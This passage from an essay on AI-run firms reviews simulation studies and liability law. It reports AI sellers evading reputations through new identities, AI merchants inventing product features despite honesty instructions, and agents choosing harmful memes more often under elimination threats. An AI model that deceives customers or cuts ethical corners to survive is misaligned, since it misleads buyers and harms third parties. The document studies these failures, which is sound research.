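Ratings have another weakness that may matter more for AI-run firms. Sellers could discard a bad reputation by returning to the market under a new identity, and did so about eleven times per run. When the researchers asked sellers to imagine that the current round was the last, all chose to sell poor products to increase their final profit. A human shopkeeper who wants a fresh start has to find new premises and perhaps leave town, but an AI-run online shop may need only a new name. A deposit avoids the problem because the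 cheated buyer can collect it even if the seller disappears.

### Penalties based on complaints

A guarantee works only if somebody can prove that the product is not what the seller promised. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, looked for a penalty that a platform could use when it sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Their simulated merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogs and could invent attractive features, such as "fully waterproof." The merchants ran on the models Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

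AI merchants rarely invented product features when their product differed from their rivals', but did so much more often when many merchants sold the same thing. This is some of the most direct support for Shleifer's prediction in any test of AI sellers, though lying about a product attracts customers rather than cutting costs. Even when merchants were instructed to be honest, between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added under competitive pressure were still invented.

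After each round, the platform reduced a merchant's rating by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share the platform ignores, r is the merchant's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In the main simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and the platform ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5 percent. Honest merchants kept all their sales as a result, whereas a flat penalty on every complaint cost them 9 percent. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good ratings, because buyers trust them and are slower to notice a lie. With λ at 3.6, a merchant with a perfect rating lost 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating for the same excess complaints.

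A lower rating protected buyers even from a merchant that kept lying, because fewer of them bought from it. But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became much more honest only when the researchers followed a fall in the rating with a short note prompting the model to reconsider what might have caused it. With this note and a lasting memory of it, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. An unrelated note at the same moments had no effect. Explaining the penalty in the instructions every round didn't work nearly as well, since about half of the added features were still invented.

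After a run of complaints, these models apparently needed a note to make them consider why their sales had collapsed, which a human merchant would hardly need. The platform can lower a rating, but the owner usually controls what the model reads and so decides whether to add such a note. Owners have a reason to add one if they are losing sales, but not if their customers never find out about the unethical practice.

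Customers may often fail to detect unethical practices. When Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features, the buyers chose the dishonest one at least 80 percent of the time. They had no way of knowing which features were real, so lying was profitable until complaints arrived. The simulation left out merchants who collude and buyers who learn from experience, and all four models it used are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

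### The threat of elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave worse when their survival depends on what they earn. Ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, played investors who chose a meme about a news event and an online community to post it in, and earned points for its popularity. Some memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs or spread false claims about a public figure. Moderators removed about 30 percent of the harmful memes and deducted points.

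In the high-pressure version, agents had to reach 50,000 points or leave the simulation. All ten models chose harmful memes more often than in the low-pressure version, by an average of 15 percentage points. A follow-up tested the parts of this pressure separately on three of the models. A higher target, threatening language and an order to earn as much as possible made no clear difference by themselves. A calmly worded elimination rule raised the share of harmful choices from about 30 to 39 percent.

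Like the shutdown threat in Vending-Bench, this rule imitates Shleifer's survival channel. When three of the models advised a client under the same pressure, with only the client's money at stake, they recommended harmful memes an average of nine points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. An AI manager with nothing to lose may therefore still cut corners for an owner whose money is at risk.

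Removals did not seem to deter the agents. In a tournament between the ten models, agents chose a harmful meme 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent of the time after a round without one. This gap could appear even if removals changed nobody's behavior, because the figures combine all the agents. Agents that choose harmful memes more often also have more removals, so they make more of the choices that follow one. A better test raised the chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent and told the agents about it. Harmful choices did not fall, and the small increases could have been due to chance.

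Yet the less harmful agents finished higher. The top three chose harmful memes 22 to 23 percent of the time, and the bottom two about 90 percent. This is only partly encouraging, because Sakib and colleagues set the rewards so that the best harmful meme for each event earned about half as much, on average, as the best harmless one. The tournament therefore can't show whether misconduct is profitable in real markets. "Harmful" was also a broad category. When the researchers sorted 380 harmful choices by hand, they judged 228 to be merely edgy.

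The agents kept making choices that lost them points, perhaps because they assumed that shocking content was popular. A fine that makes misconduct unprofitable deters only a decision-maker who notices the loss. Penalties could still work through the owner, who can read the accounts and replace a manager that keeps losing money. An owner who chose the tournament's winner over its last-place finisher would have cut harmful choices by about three quarters, even without caring about harm. But if harmful choices were more profitable, the same method would select the most harmful manager.

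### Punishing a firm whose manager owns nothing

A court can't take money from an AI manager that has none, and prison doesn't deter it. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, with no duties or direct liability. Some advocates want to make AI systems legal persons, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls it "an empty formality" to make a machine pay damages if it owns nothing. Owners and manufacturers could then blame the machine while victims collected nothing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes the same danger and mentions compulsory insurance as one possible safeguard.

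For now, legal responsibility generally falls on the people and companies behind the AI. Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had invented a refund policy, was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. In the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), courts and regulators will generally hold the humans and companies behind an agent responsible, and a California law bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm.

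English law seems to lead to a similar result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a statement by legal experts on harms that nobody intended. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that an AI can't be liable, so someone else must be. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) adds that a business can't avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, but that developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for harms they couldn't have foreseen.

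That leaves much of the risk with the shop owner, although the developer may have more influence over how the AI manager behaves. An owner who never told the AI to lie may dispute being at fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says that AI companies' liability in the United States will probably depend on negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard to prove while standards are still forming. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts could sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. It's harder to infer fault from a low price that a supplier agreed to after an AI lied about a competing quote. In the European Union, people harmed by a defective AI system may not have to prove fault if the product goes on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who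 is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*.

Even when a rule is clear, regulators may be unable to collect a large enough fine, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a woman owns twenty AI-run shops, each through a separate company. If a fine bankrupts one company, she keeps the other nineteen, and the same AI can manage a replacement the following week. Owners of human-run shops can also divide a business this way, but they have to find a willing manager for each company. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that algorithms could operate through legal entities beyond the effective reach of regulation.

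Identical managers could also make enforcement easier. An inspector who finds one shop's AI hiding the ages of a supplier's workers has good reason to check the other nineteen, and a regulator could test the model before any shop uses it. This is reasoning rather than evidence, but it suggests that penalties should depend on how many shops use the same model and instructions, not only on what one company did.

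In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company with identifiable human owners and AI management that could hold property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. They expect the AI managers to avoid fines that would use up money and computing power, because an AI needs both to pursue almost any goal. They also expect badly organized A-corps to run out of resources and disappear.

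The proposal would make it easier to trace an AI's actions to an owner. It is less certain that its incentives would work, because the simulated merchants and meme investors often failed to change course after a penalty. Better models may respond more sensibly. But selection would remove A-corps that waste money through poor organization, whether or not they mistreat people. If regulators rarely caught misconduct, the survivors could include well-organized companies that used child labor.

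### Growth that people do not receive

Shleifer's long-run optimism assumes that growth makes people richer. That assumption could fail if AI-run firms created growth without raising most people's incomes. These firms are still too few and too unprofitable to provide evidence, so the discussion below relies on reasoning.

Suppose a town has 1,000 families, each with an income of $40,000, and AI-run firms add $40 million a year to what the town produces. If everyone shares the gain equally, each family has $80,000, and many may be willing to pay an extra dollar for shoes made by adults. If ten families own the firms and keep all the gain, each of them has more than $4 million. They may gladly pay the extra dollar, but they need only so many shoes. If each of them buys 50 pairs a year and every other family buys 10, the ten families buy less than 5 percent of the town's shoes.

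Cheaper goods could spread the benefit more widely. If competition between AI-run firms lowered all prices by 20 percent, a family with an income of $40,000 could buy what used to cost $50,000. But if AI also replaced a parent who earned $15,000 of that income, the remaining $25,000 would buy only what used to cost $31,250. In Basu and Van's model, such a loss could send children back to work. Children might not return to work if machines were cheaper than child labor too, but their families would still be poor.

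Governments could restore the link by taxing the firms' profits and using the money to support families and pay inspectors. Ethical conduct could then improve with growth even if wages did not rise. But Shleifer's optimism would depend much more on governments, and he had little faith in them.

Friedman's argument would have the same problem without such a policy, because it also depends on most people's living standards rising. The firms' owners might still spend some of their new wealth on better-behaved managers.
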